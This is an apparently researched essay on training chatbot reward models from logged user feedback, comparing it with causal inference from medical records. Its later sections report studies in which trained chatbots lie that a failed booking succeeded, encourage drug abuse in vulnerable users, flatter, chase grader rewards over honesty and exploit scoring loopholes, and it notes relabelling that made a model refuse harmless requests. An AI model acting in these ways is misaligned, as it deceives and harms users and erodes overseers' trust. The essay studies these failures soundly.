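Wang and colleagues simulated the copying in these tests rather than recording it from users. They took datasets with known ratings and split the answers at the median into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. By their description, they then hid or restored copies at random until a chosen share of the satisfactory answers had one. Every satisfactory answer therefore had the same chance of being copied, whatever its topic or format. The data lacked the difference in copying between factual answers and open conversation that motivates the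 method.

When satisfied users are equally likely to copy any answer, naive training should already rank answers correctly. Suppose two answers satisfy 80% and 40% of users, and half of the satisfied users copy. A naive model will predict 40% and 20%. These underestimates lower R², but the better answer still ranks first. Consistent with this, ImplicitRM's lead over naive training on UltraFeedback shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of satisfactory answers that were copied rose from 10% to 90%.

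But rescaling can't be the only benefit. An AI judge rated 93% of a language model's responses to a set of harmful requests as safe when the team trained the model against ImplicitRM's reward, and 84% when they trained it against the naive reward. The obvious next test is a simulation in which copying varies with topic and format.

*CausalRM*, by Wang, Pan and colleagues, deals with a related problem: people are more likely to react to answers they feel strongly about. Suppose 100 users love an answer and 900 mildly dislike it, and that half of the first group vote but only 5% of the second. The answer will get 50 votes for and 45 against. Counting each vote for it twice and each vote against it 20 times restores the true split of 100 to 900. The same weighting corrected the placebo data in the Coronary Drug Project. Both uses require a good estimate of each person's chance of being in the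 data, but a log shows the opinions only of those who voted.

CausalRM also models mistaken feedback. Its reported gains are 49.2% on one set of safety tests and 32.7% on another, but safety tests don't show whether the method has recovered what users thought.

### Rewards from real conversations

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used real user feedback from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels, from explicit rejection of the previous answer to explicit satisfaction with it.

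In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82% expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. To find more positive examples, the researchers counted an engaged follow-up question as approval. They also counted some neutral messages as positive if the user had shown approval nearby in the same conversation. They then dropped the remaining neutral messages and trained a reward model, WildReward, on the 186,000 examples left.

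They compared it with eight conventional reward models, most of them trained on large collections of paired comparisons. Each test measures how often a reward model's judgments match the known labels on a set of answers.

| Test | WildReward (8 billion parameters) | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the factual answer despite misleading style or length (RM-Bench, hard) | 69.7% | 62.8% |
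| Picking correct answers (PPE Correctness) | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Predicting human preferences (PPE Human) | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| General mixture (RewardBench) | 86.0% | 95.1% |

The first two rows are encouraging. Whether an answer is factually correct doesn't depend on the asker's mood or purpose, so confounding in the logs is unlikely to explain the agreement. A plausible explanation is that people complain when a chatbot gives them a long, polished but wrong answer, and the reward model learned from those complaints.

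Some of WildReward's performance may come from sources other than user feedback. Peng and colleagues built it on Qwen3, a newer language model than those behind most of its rivals, and did not test how Qwen3 performs when trained on conventional comparisons. The labelling model also received the conversations as input, so its own assessment of an answer may have influenced how it labelled the user's reply.

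These tests measure agreement with labels, not whether anyone was better off. The researchers ran a test closer to users' experience on 948 further examples from WildChat, where WildReward predicted whether the user's reaction was positive or negative better than the conventional models did. But the labels for those examples came from the same procedure as the training labels, so reproducing that procedure's mistakes would have raised WildReward's score. New data from the same source contain the same confounding, as with Upworthy's monthly swings.

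The researchers did catch one serious problem. Users often complained when the chatbot refused a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on those complaints learned to mark refusals down. They had gpt-oss-120b look for complaints about justified refusals, and it found 572, or 0.3% of the examples. Changing those labels had an enormous effect on the smaller version of WildReward:

| | Original labels | 572 labels changed |
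|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 97.0% | 72.0% |

The change helped overall, but it made the model refuse harmless requests far too often. The refusals did cause the complaints, so no adjustment for confounding would have found this problem, and someone had to decide that the users' displeasure shouldn't count.

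Peng and colleagues also trained a language model using WildReward as the reward model. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 for the same training with a conventional reward model. The largest gains were on open-ended requests, where an AI judge compares the answers. They did not run an A/B test with users. They also found that, for the same number of examples, reward models did better when the examples came from ten times as many people. This is a good reason to worry when a few enthusiastic users supply most of the positive feedback.

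### Checking a correction against an experiment

The best test of a correction would be to apply it to a real log and compare the results with A/B tests on the same users, as medical researchers do when they emulate trials. None of the corrections above has been tested this way, and there appears to be no published example of such a test for a language model's reward.

The closest study, *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026), addresses the slightly different question of how to compare language models when users choose which one to use. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for brevity and then rate it highly, so the model's average rating partly reflects who uses it.

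Their solution combines a small experiment, which assigns models to users at random, with replay. A developer can store a prompt and run any model on it later to see what that model would have written. Doctors have no counterpart to this, since nobody can send a patient back to January to try the other drug. The experiment supplies a rule for scoring answers, and the developer applies the rule to the replayed ones:

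value of a model for a prompt = average score of the answers it generates to that prompt.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, the experiment and the replay are enough to make the comparison valid. The log only makes the estimates less noisy. One assumption is that a user's hidden traits affect the model's answer only through the recorded prompt. That is reasonable for a single question but not for a long exchange in which the user's mood shapes every turn.

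Researchers tested the idea on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. An AI judge had scored each summary on qualities such as accuracy and brevity, and the researchers invented four types of user who valued these qualities differently. From these scores they created logs, in which the type of user influenced which model was chosen, and experiments, in which it did not. They measured regret, the average gap in score between the best model for an article and the one each method recommended.

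| Ratings used | Regret (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 20 randomised | 0.0170 |
| 200 randomised | 0.0121 |
| 2,000 logged | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 logged | 0.0123 |

Two hundred randomised ratings did about as well as 20,000 logged ones. The log was more useful when the experiment was tiny. These differences are small, and the ranking of the methods depended on the definition of a good summary. When only very high scores counted as good, using the experiment alone beat pooling it with the log (0.0376 against 0.0423). Because the researchers designed the confounding, the study can't show how biased a real company's log is.

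Randomised ratings seem a sensible use of money for a large chatbot company, which could use them to check whatever correction it applies to the log. Jin and Syrgkanis describe experiments as costly and disruptive, which is true for many businesses. But Meta's A/B test covered millions of prompts, so a large chatbot company can afford far more than 200 randomised ratings.

However, the company would have to keep the records from its experiment separate. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates an A/B test of two recommender systems. System A uses one fact about each case and system B uses two. If both keep learning from a shared log, A also learns from B's choices, which depended on a fact A doesn't have. An analyst who doesn't know why a doctor chose a drug has the same problem. In the simulation, A performed worse throughout the test because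 of the shared log, so the comparison would have been biased in B's favor. Giving each system its own log removed the problem but left each with less data. The same problem could affect companies that retrain on new user feedback during an A/B test.

Even if the experiment is clean, the proof by Jin and Syrgkanis covers only the kinds of answers that appeared in it, because there are no randomised ratings from which to learn a score for other kinds.

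## What changes when a model is optimised against the estimate?

Training a language model on a learned reward changes the model, whereas a hormone tablet stays the same whatever a study finds. The training makes high-scoring answers more common, including kinds of answer that the log barely contains.

Han and colleagues at Meta trained two versions of their model with a reward for predicted heart reactions, giving it three times as much weight in the second. Users often tap the heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of responses without the heart reward, 2.0% with the smaller weight and 2.8% with the larger. In the live test, hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, but scores on a separate reward for helpfulness fell by about 4% and 16%. When a user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained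 version replied with one farewell after another.

Beforehand, the reward model's average score had correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts in A/B tests across ten other versions of the chatbot. But Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, so nothing had pushed them towards farewells.

Medicine has no real equivalent of this search for high scores. Several other differences also count against a learned reward, and a few count in its favour:

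| A medical treatment | A model trained on a learned reward | Trust in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is the same after the study | Training favours new answers that score highly | Lower |
| A drug can't change whether a death counts | An answer can change the opinion of the person rating it | Lower |
| A drug works the same way whoever is measuring | A model can learn what its grader rewards | Lower |
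| The dose and ingredients are known | Text varies in many ways at once | Lower |
| Randomised trials often take years | A/B tests can take days | Higher |
| Notes omit many of the doctor's reasons | The company can store every prompt and answer | Higher |
| Patients can't undo a treatment | The company can restore the old model | Higher |

### Answers missing from the log

To estimate a drug's effect from records, researchers need comparable patients who did and did not take it, a requirement called overlap, or positivity. If doctors give a drug to every patient over 80, no record shows how such patients fare without it, so an analyst can only extrapolate from younger patients. *A framework for causal inference* (2020) explains that estimates are reliable only where the groups overlap. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) notes that overlap is also harder to achieve when there are many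 traits to match. For example, twenty yes-or-no traits make over a million combinations.

Chatbot logs should, in principle, have less hidden confounding than medical records but worse overlap. A doctor chooses a drug after seeing the patient and leaves much of what she saw out of the notes. A chatbot generates its answer from text that the company can store, plus some randomness. If the log held many answers by one model to the same prompt, an analyst could compare them without worrying about the users' moods or purposes. But long prompts hardly ever recur, and most get a single answer. Pooling similar prompts gives more comparisons but reintroduces differences between users.

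Training makes the overlap worse, because it moves the model away from the answers in the log. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this with a number they call coverage:

C = average, over the new model's answers, of (new probability of the answer / original probability).

If the new model always gives an answer that the original gave 1% of the time, C is 100. Suppose the reward's typical error on the original model's answers is 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues prove that any method of using such a reward can, in the worst case, fall short of the best achievable model by at least

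¼ × √(C × error²) = ¼ × √(100 × 0.01) = 0.25.

### How far can a developer push a score?

Over-optimisation is training against a reward past the point where a higher score means a better result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model's scores as the true reward instead. They labelled comparisons with this model, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and then optimised against the smaller models.

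The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling: generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. This moves the chosen answers away from the starting model by a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true reward follows

true reward = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve rises, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

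| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers does about as much good as choosing from four, although the score the developer sees keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, they found a similar curve, d(α − β log d).

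They attribute the fall in real reward mostly to answers unlike any in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better up to the longest in the data, but worse beyond that. Noise in the scores, which causes the winner's curse, makes the real gain smaller than the score suggests, but under ordinary assumptions it doesn't make the real reward fall. They expect confounding, such as a misleading link between length and quality, to have much the same effect. If they are right, a developer could remove all the confounding from a log and still train the model past the point where real reward peaks.

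The experiment also left out the problem that hearts in real logs can mismeasure what is good. The large reward model supplied both the labels and the true reward, so the labels always matched the true reward.

### What has later work confirmed or revised?

Later studies have found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4 as the judge, found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods with no separate reward model. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward can get worse once n passes a threshold. They also saw accuracy rise and then fall on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The answers to these problems can be checked, so the fall isn't caused by using one reward model to judge another.

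It isn't inevitable, though. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible curves, including steady improvement and a dip followed by a recovery. Developers can also lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this with a second network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When it predicts these poorly, the answer is probably unlike the training data, so the method lowers its score. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K kept improving as n grew.

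The main revision concerns the amount of data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that

achievable gain grows in proportion to √min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence the developer allows. Whichever is smaller sets the limit, so extra optimisation is useful only up to about the logarithm of the amount of data. In best-of-n sampling, K is roughly log n − 1, so a developer with twice as many comparisons could usefully choose from about twice as many answers.

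They tested the part of the rule about data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. That part explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains when the labels were exact and about 95% when they were noisy, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. Under both fits, the benefit of adding data shrinks quickly. If the gain were proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. This is a best case for observational data, because the labels contained noise but no confounding.

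Weak optimisation can also change a model's behaviour in the opposite direction from strong optimisation, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers. Honest answers all score 5. Of the flattering answers, one in 20 is so charming that it scores 10, and the rest score 0. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers cuts flattery from 20% to about 6%. Choosing the best of 100 raises it to 63%, because the 100 will usually include at least one charming answer. A developer who tested only the choice between two would conclude that the reward discourages flattery.

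### Changing the rater's mind

A thumbs-up depends on the user's opinion, which the answer itself can influence, whereas a heart attack is counted whatever the patient thinks of the drug.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a small chatbot trained repeatedly on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users who learned of the error gave poor ratings. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, it stopped lying but learned to discourage the trip instead.

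In another setting, only 2% of users gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged habits such as drug abuse. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change. An A/B test that looked only at averages could easily miss this behaviour too.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour, so their results show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 real conversations with Claude, though a person in crisis won't necessarily reward bad advice.

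Later simulations had similar results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that a small proportion of biased users was enough to make a model significantly less honest. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) also found that training for persuasion alone produced misbehaviour, but that safeguards could reduce it.

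Still, a sycophantic model didn't necessarily get that way from training on people's approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Those models learned from prepared pairs of answers rather than reactions from their own users, so training on users' thumbs and hearts could have a larger effect.

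### Learning what the grader rewards

A model may also learn to aim for a high score from the grader, the process that scores its answers in training, instead of aiming to do the task. This is hard to detect because both aims lead to the same answers whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

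| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so later in training the model's honesty depended much more on what its grader supposedly rewarded. The training run included no safety training, and the grader scored code automatically. Nobody has shown the same growth in a chatbot trained on hearts. But if it happens there, good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of good behaviour where the model detects no grader.

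### Where software has the advantage

Developers can get experimental evidence much faster than doctors can. Han and colleagues trained each version of their model in one or two days before the live test.

Fast experiments can still be imprecise when the outcome is rare. Each version received a million prompts, but only one response in a thousand got a heart, so the 95% confidence interval around the 9.7% increase runs from about 1% to 19%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because Meta assigned users at random but calculated the interval as if every prompt were independent. A few users who tap hearts often could shift the result. The evidence for the 28% increase is stronger, with an interval from about 19% to 37%.

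A company can also restore the previous model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This limits how long a bad reward does damage, provided someone notices, but it doesn't undo decisions users have already made on the model's advice.

A developer can collect new feedback on the new model's answers, which is perhaps the most useful advantage because it restores some of the overlap that training removed. Gao and colleagues estimated that, in reinforcement learning, dividing the same total movement into k rounds, with a fresh reward model each time, would add β × d × log k to the true reward. Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from retraining.

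A little evidence comes from A/B tests of a live video recommender. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training on users' direct reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. The difference is small, and watch time is also a surrogate.

Collecting fresh feedback doesn't stop a model from influencing its raters. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings after every round, and their chatbot still learned to lie about bookings.

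### What exactly was the treatment?

A log can store every word of an answer without showing which words mattered. Warmth, for example, could mean a compliment, an exclamation mark or a sentence of sympathy, and each might affect users differently. This makes it hard to apply consistency, one of the conditions for inferring cause and effect from a record. A tablet's dose can be defined in milligrams, but two analysts could define warmth differently and get different effects from the same log, without either making a mistake.

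A/B tests don't solve this problem, because they usually compare whole models. Han and colleagues checked that average answer length had changed by no more than 2%. But the versions trained on hearts also had a more cheerful tone, said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Random assignment shows that these versions received more hearts, but not which change was responsible.

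A developer could test farewells separately by deleting the farewell from a random half of the answers that contain one. Warmth would be harder to test, because removing a sentence of sympathy also removes some of the answer's content.

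## Would the warning signs have flagged bad rewards?

A developer has to decide whether to train on a log before there is a trained model to test. The features that seemed to matter in medicine suggest seven questions, most of which a developer could answer from the log and the training plan:

1. Who chose to give the signal?
2. What does the signal stand in for, and how could a user produce it without benefiting?
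3. Does exposure or timing drive it, such as the number of people who saw the answer?
4. Does it respond to something that cannot matter? A negative control can test this.
5. How strong would a bias have to be to explain it? The E-value gives a rough answer for any one feature.
6. Does it agree with a randomised comparison?
7. How hard will training push on it?

Meta already uses a shorter checklist. Han and colleagues admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes", but they recommend signals that are plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. Hearts met all three criteria. New users whose first-day reactions included ten percentage points more hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after adjustment for how much they had used the chatbot that day. Friendly people may be more likely both to tap hearts and to come back, so the link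 could be confounded. Meta could not have predicted from this checklist that its model would learn to say "bye".

### Five signals, seven questions

In the table, "warning" means the known facts give a reason for doubt, "clear" means they are reassuring, and "unknown" means nobody has published an answer. The grades are rough, and some could reasonably be the opposite.

| | ChatGPT thumbs | Stack Exchange votes | Headline clicks | Copied answers | WildReward's conversation feedback |
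|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave it? | Warning: volunteers | Warning: volunteers | Clear: the click rate covers everyone shown the headline | Warning: people inclined to copy | Warning: most users express no opinion |
| What does it stand in for? | Warning: benefit to the user | Warning: a good answer | Clear, if clicks are the goal | Warning: satisfaction | Warning: a good answer |
| Exposure or timing? | Unknown | Warning: scores follow page views | Warning: some months draw more clicks | Unknown | Unknown |
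| Something that cannot matter? | Unknown | Warning: the day of posting | Warning: the month of publication | Unknown | Clear: resists misleading style and length |
| How strong a bias? | Unknown | Warning: E-value of 1.4 for Mondays | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Randomised comparison? | Clear: users liked the model in an A/B test | Unknown | Clear: it often picked A/B test winners | Unknown | Unknown |
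| How hard a push? | Warning: reinforcement learning | Warning: preference training | Clear: it only ranked existing headlines | Warning: reinforcement learning | Warning: preference training |
| What happened? | OpenAI withdrew the model | The model overused a greeting | It judged headlines fairly well | No test on real copies | Better benchmark scores, no test on users |

Thumbs, copies and WildReward have the same three warnings. Counting warnings would therefore not have distinguished the thumbs signal, which OpenAI believes helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, from WildReward, which improved a model's scores. The thumbs signal even had an A/B test in its favour.

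The questions about who gave the signal and what it stands in for raise a warning for every signal except clicks. Almost any reaction that users volunteer would fail both, so the questions are little help in choosing between such signals, but they are more useful for finding what to repair. For example, a developer who asks how a good answer could displease users may well think of refusals to help with something dangerous.

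The question about randomised comparisons could be tightened to count an A/B test only if it measures something other than the signal. That would remove the false reassurance about thumbs, but also some of the best evidence for headline clicks, because Upworthy's experiments measured clicks too. The stricter rule is right when the company wants something beyond the signal, but a site that only wants clicks can ignore it.

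Stack Exchange votes have the most warnings, but they are not a fair test of the questions. Loghmani knew about the weekday pattern before adding "Happy Monday!" to the answers, and that pattern accounts for three of the six warnings. The pattern also doesn't show that votes are useless as a whole. Loghmani modelled the data on earlier research that used such votes for preliminary training and then relied on human feedback. Votes could be a good guide to whether an answer is correct but a poor guide to how it should open, much as the nurses' records were right about strokes but wrong about heart attacks.

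Only one signal has a published figure from which to calculate an E-value, and that figure covers a single feature. OpenAI could probably fill in most of the unknowns in the thumbs column from its own records.

### What could anyone have known beforehand?

A warning counts as foresight if someone could have given it from the log and the plan, without seeing what the trained model did. OpenAI had good reason to suspect that thumbs ratings would reward flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), published 18 months before the GPT-4o update, used a language model to describe pairs of answers by 24 features, then estimated which features predicted people's choices. Agreeing with the user's beliefs made an answer more likely to be chosen. The estimates for explicit and implicit agreement were hard to separate, so neither is reliable alone, but the general warning was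 clear. OpenAI could have run the same analysis on its thumbs data.

It would have been much harder to predict that the combined changes would weaken the main reward enough to matter, because each had looked beneficial on its own. If the update had turned out well, few people would now cite the expert testers' feeling that the model was slightly off.

Peng and colleagues spotted the main problem with WildReward before building the dataset, when they read 200 follow-up messages and noticed users complaining about correct refusals. But they learned how much this mattered only by training reward models with and without the 572 changed labels. Han and colleagues noticed a similar bias against refusals in their heart data. They tried to filter out the offending examples with a small safety classifier, but it made little difference. A similar warning sign thus preceded a dramatic improvement in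 one project and almost none in the other, perhaps because the two teams used different remedies.

Meta's problem with farewells is easier to see in hindsight. Anyone could have found the link between "bye" and hearts in the training data, but the paper uses it to explain what the model had already done. Hearts also tended to go to encouraging messages and to factual answers that seemed correct. An analyst searching the data in advance would have found a long list of features associated with hearts, many of them desirable, and would have had to guess which one training would exaggerate.

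Medical researchers are also tempted to explain failures afterwards. In one of the nutrition pairs, the trial and the cohort study disagreed about selenium and bowel cancer. The trial tested people from the United States, Canada and Puerto Rico, while the cohort study followed Danes. Stadelmaier and colleagues suggest that differences in ethnicity, health care or lifestyle may explain the disagreement. That is plausible, but such differences would be a useful warning sign only if they were less common among the pairs that agreed.

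### Most flagged signals could be sound

Even a fairly accurate sign can be wrong about most of the signals it flags, because sound signals may greatly outnumber bad ones. In the comparison of single nutrition studies, trial and cohort study disagreed in 9 of 54 pairs, or 17%. Suppose that 17% of learned rewards are bad too. Suppose also that a warning sign catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 30% of the sound ones. These last two figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. For 1,000 rewards, the results would be:

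| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 136 | 34 | 170 |
| Sound | 249 | 581 | 830 |
| Total | 385 | 615 | 1,000 |

Only 136 of the 385 flagged rewards are bad, or about 35%. In general,

share of flagged rewards that are bad = (c × b) / (c × b + f × (1 − b)),

where b is the share of all rewards that are bad, c is the share of bad ones that the sign catches, and f is the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags.

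A developer who rejected every flagged reward would discard nearly two sound ones for each bad one. The sign would still be useful for deciding what to test first, because a flag raises the chance that a reward is bad from 17% to 35%, and having no flag lowers it to about 6%.

The share of learned rewards that are bad may be far above or below 17%. If half were bad, 73% of the flagged rewards would be bad, but so would 22% of the unflagged ones. "Disagreed" is also an imprecise proxy for "bad". Stadelmaier and colleagues found 11 conflicts among all 64 of their pairs, including those with continuous outcomes such as weight, and in six of the 11 the two studies' estimates were in the same direction.

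Checking more warning signs doesn't automatically help. If each of seven signs wrongly flagged 30% of sound rewards, and the errors were independent, only 8% of sound rewards would pass all seven. A developer could instead act only when two particular signs both flagged a reward. Under the same assumptions, 59% of the rewards flagged twice would be bad, but the pair would catch only 64% of the bad ones. Real signs overlap, as the weekday pattern did, so a second flag would usually add less information than these figures imply.

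The assumed accuracy may also be too high. Stadelmaier and colleagues found that neither differences between the studies' questions nor poor ratings for risk of bias were statistically significant predictors of the ratio between trial and cohort results. A rating one level worse for the cohort study was associated with an 11% lower ratio, but the confidence interval runs from 28% lower to 6% higher.

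This is weak evidence against the warning signs. The researchers had chosen close matches and rated only five of the 64 pairs as loosely matched, so there was little variation to learn from. They also tested for a shift in one direction, which would miss a flaw whose errors cancel out on average.

### Has anyone tested such signs in advance?

No one appears to have registered predictions about rewards learned from logs and then checked those predictions against randomised outcomes. The nearest work on prediction uses rewards that a program calculates. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict when a model learning to write code would start exploiting loopholes in the scoring. They recorded 325 training runs and defined the start of cheating as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its attempts.

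The obvious warning sign, how often a model cheats before training, was a poor guide because some models that cheated more at the start took much longer to reach the onset. The order of the tasks, the number of attempts per task and the size of each training step also mattered. Putting easy tasks before hard ones made cheating worse.

Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that learns from earlier runs how each kind of attempt changes later behaviour. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict eight training plans for a larger one. Its typical error in predicting the onset was 11%, compared with 24% for a forecast based on five real runs of the same plan. They also used it to choose a new task order, and models trained in that order went 97% longer before the onset. Because they chose the order before training the models, this result tested the simulator's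 ability to predict.

But a program could recognise each case of cheating, whereas none can reliably detect whether a user benefited. The simulator also needed earlier runs in the same setting. The equivalent for logged rewards would be a collection of past rewards with known outcomes, which nobody has published.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether tests of a reward model predict the quality of the language model it trains. They trained language models with different reward models and put them on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models chosen at random. Among the best reward models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the standard test, tended to produce language models that did worse in the votes. WildReward's weak RewardBench score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it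 would train a language model.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a successor benchmark whose scores strongly predicted how well 113 reward models would choose the best of several answers. In full training, the results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family, which none of the seven questions covers.

*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out reasons for their judgements. Their accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the models they trained, while a score that also considered their reasons correlated at 0.95. The gap probably overstates the value of checking reasons. The accuracies were all between 73% and 76%, which leaves little room for a strong correlation, and the sample included the researchers' own reward models, which had been trained to give better reasons.

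For a reward learned from real users' reactions, the closest test is still Meta's comparison of predicted and actual heart reactions across ten versions of its chatbot. Han and colleagues made the comparison after the A/B tests had finished, and the outcome was the same reaction the reward was trained to predict. They also caution that slow outcomes, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to model.

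### Audits that do part of the job

Several existing tools could help a developer answer individual questions. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) describes a toolkit that measures which traits people favour in a set of feedback. Votes from Chatbot Arena barely favoured less harmful answers and did not seem to favour politeness, although two other collections did. Running such a check on logged reactions before training would show which traits a model might learn to exaggerate. It would not show whether a trait caused the reactions or merely accompanied something else that users liked.

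Other audits actively search for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one model looks for answers that fool a fixed reward model, while another learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal activity. In later training, the second model withholds the reward for suspicious answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar routine for a large language model trained on tasks. An AI agent searches the tasks for loopholes before training, the developers fix what it finds, and audits continue during training. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts.

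These methods address how a reward behaves under heavy optimization. They can find answers that exploit a reward model's errors about what users like. But if users do like flattery, a reward model that scores flattering answers highly is accurate, and the audit will find no error. The same is true of a reward model that accurately predicts which answers users copy. Wang and colleagues assume that copying an answer means approval, and they leave accidental copies and other noise for future research.

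### The missing study

A proper test would need many logged rewards, each paired with a randomised trial on an outcome that matters. It should include every reward that the participating companies consider during a set period. Including only rewards that had caused trouble, or only those that had passed internal checks, would repeat the selection problem that makes famous medical reversals a poor guide to how often reversals usually happen.

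For each reward, two or more analysts would answer the seven questions using only the log and the training plan. They would then register a definition of "bad" and the probability that the reward would meet it. One reasonable definition is that training raises the signal while the real outcome gets worse or fails to improve by an agreed amount. A trial too imprecise to tell would count as unresolved.

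The company would then train two models that differed only in whether they used the reward, and assign users to them at random. It should do this with both light and heavy training, because the two can change a model's behaviour in opposite directions. The outcome must be something other than another form of approval. For code, it could be whether the program still works a month later. For personal advice, researchers could ask users two weeks later what they did and whether they regret it. Many people would ignore the survey, so the researchers would have to pay for replies and check that response rates were similar in both groups.

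The study would have to be large. Fifty rewards with a failure rate of 17% would include only eight or nine failures. If a sign caught 80% of them, the margin of error on that 80% would be about 27 percentage points. With 300 rewards, it would be about 11 points.

Each trial would need about 9,600 users per group to have a good chance of detecting a change from 60% to 62% in the share of users who benefit. If all the rewards shared one control group, 300 trials with one level of training would need about 2.9 million users. Even if none of the rewards had any effect, seven or eight would appear significantly harmful by chance, so the researchers should repeat the trials that suggest harm.

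They should use half of the rewards to refine the signs and keep the other half for a final test, so that nobody can fit the signs to the results they're tested on, as may have happened with RCT-DUPLICATE's close emulations. The final test should also check whether the analysts' predictions beat a simple forecast that gives every reward the average failure rate, because the checklist isn't worth using if they don't.

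Only a large chatbot company has enough users for the full study, and it would have to agree in advance to publish the failures. A university group could try a smaller version with open models and public conversations. Testing 20 rewards against a shared control group would take about 32,000 paid participants to detect a difference of five percentage points. Probably only three or four rewards would fail, too few to judge any warning sign, but the smaller study would show whether researchers can measure benefit well enough to attempt the larger one.
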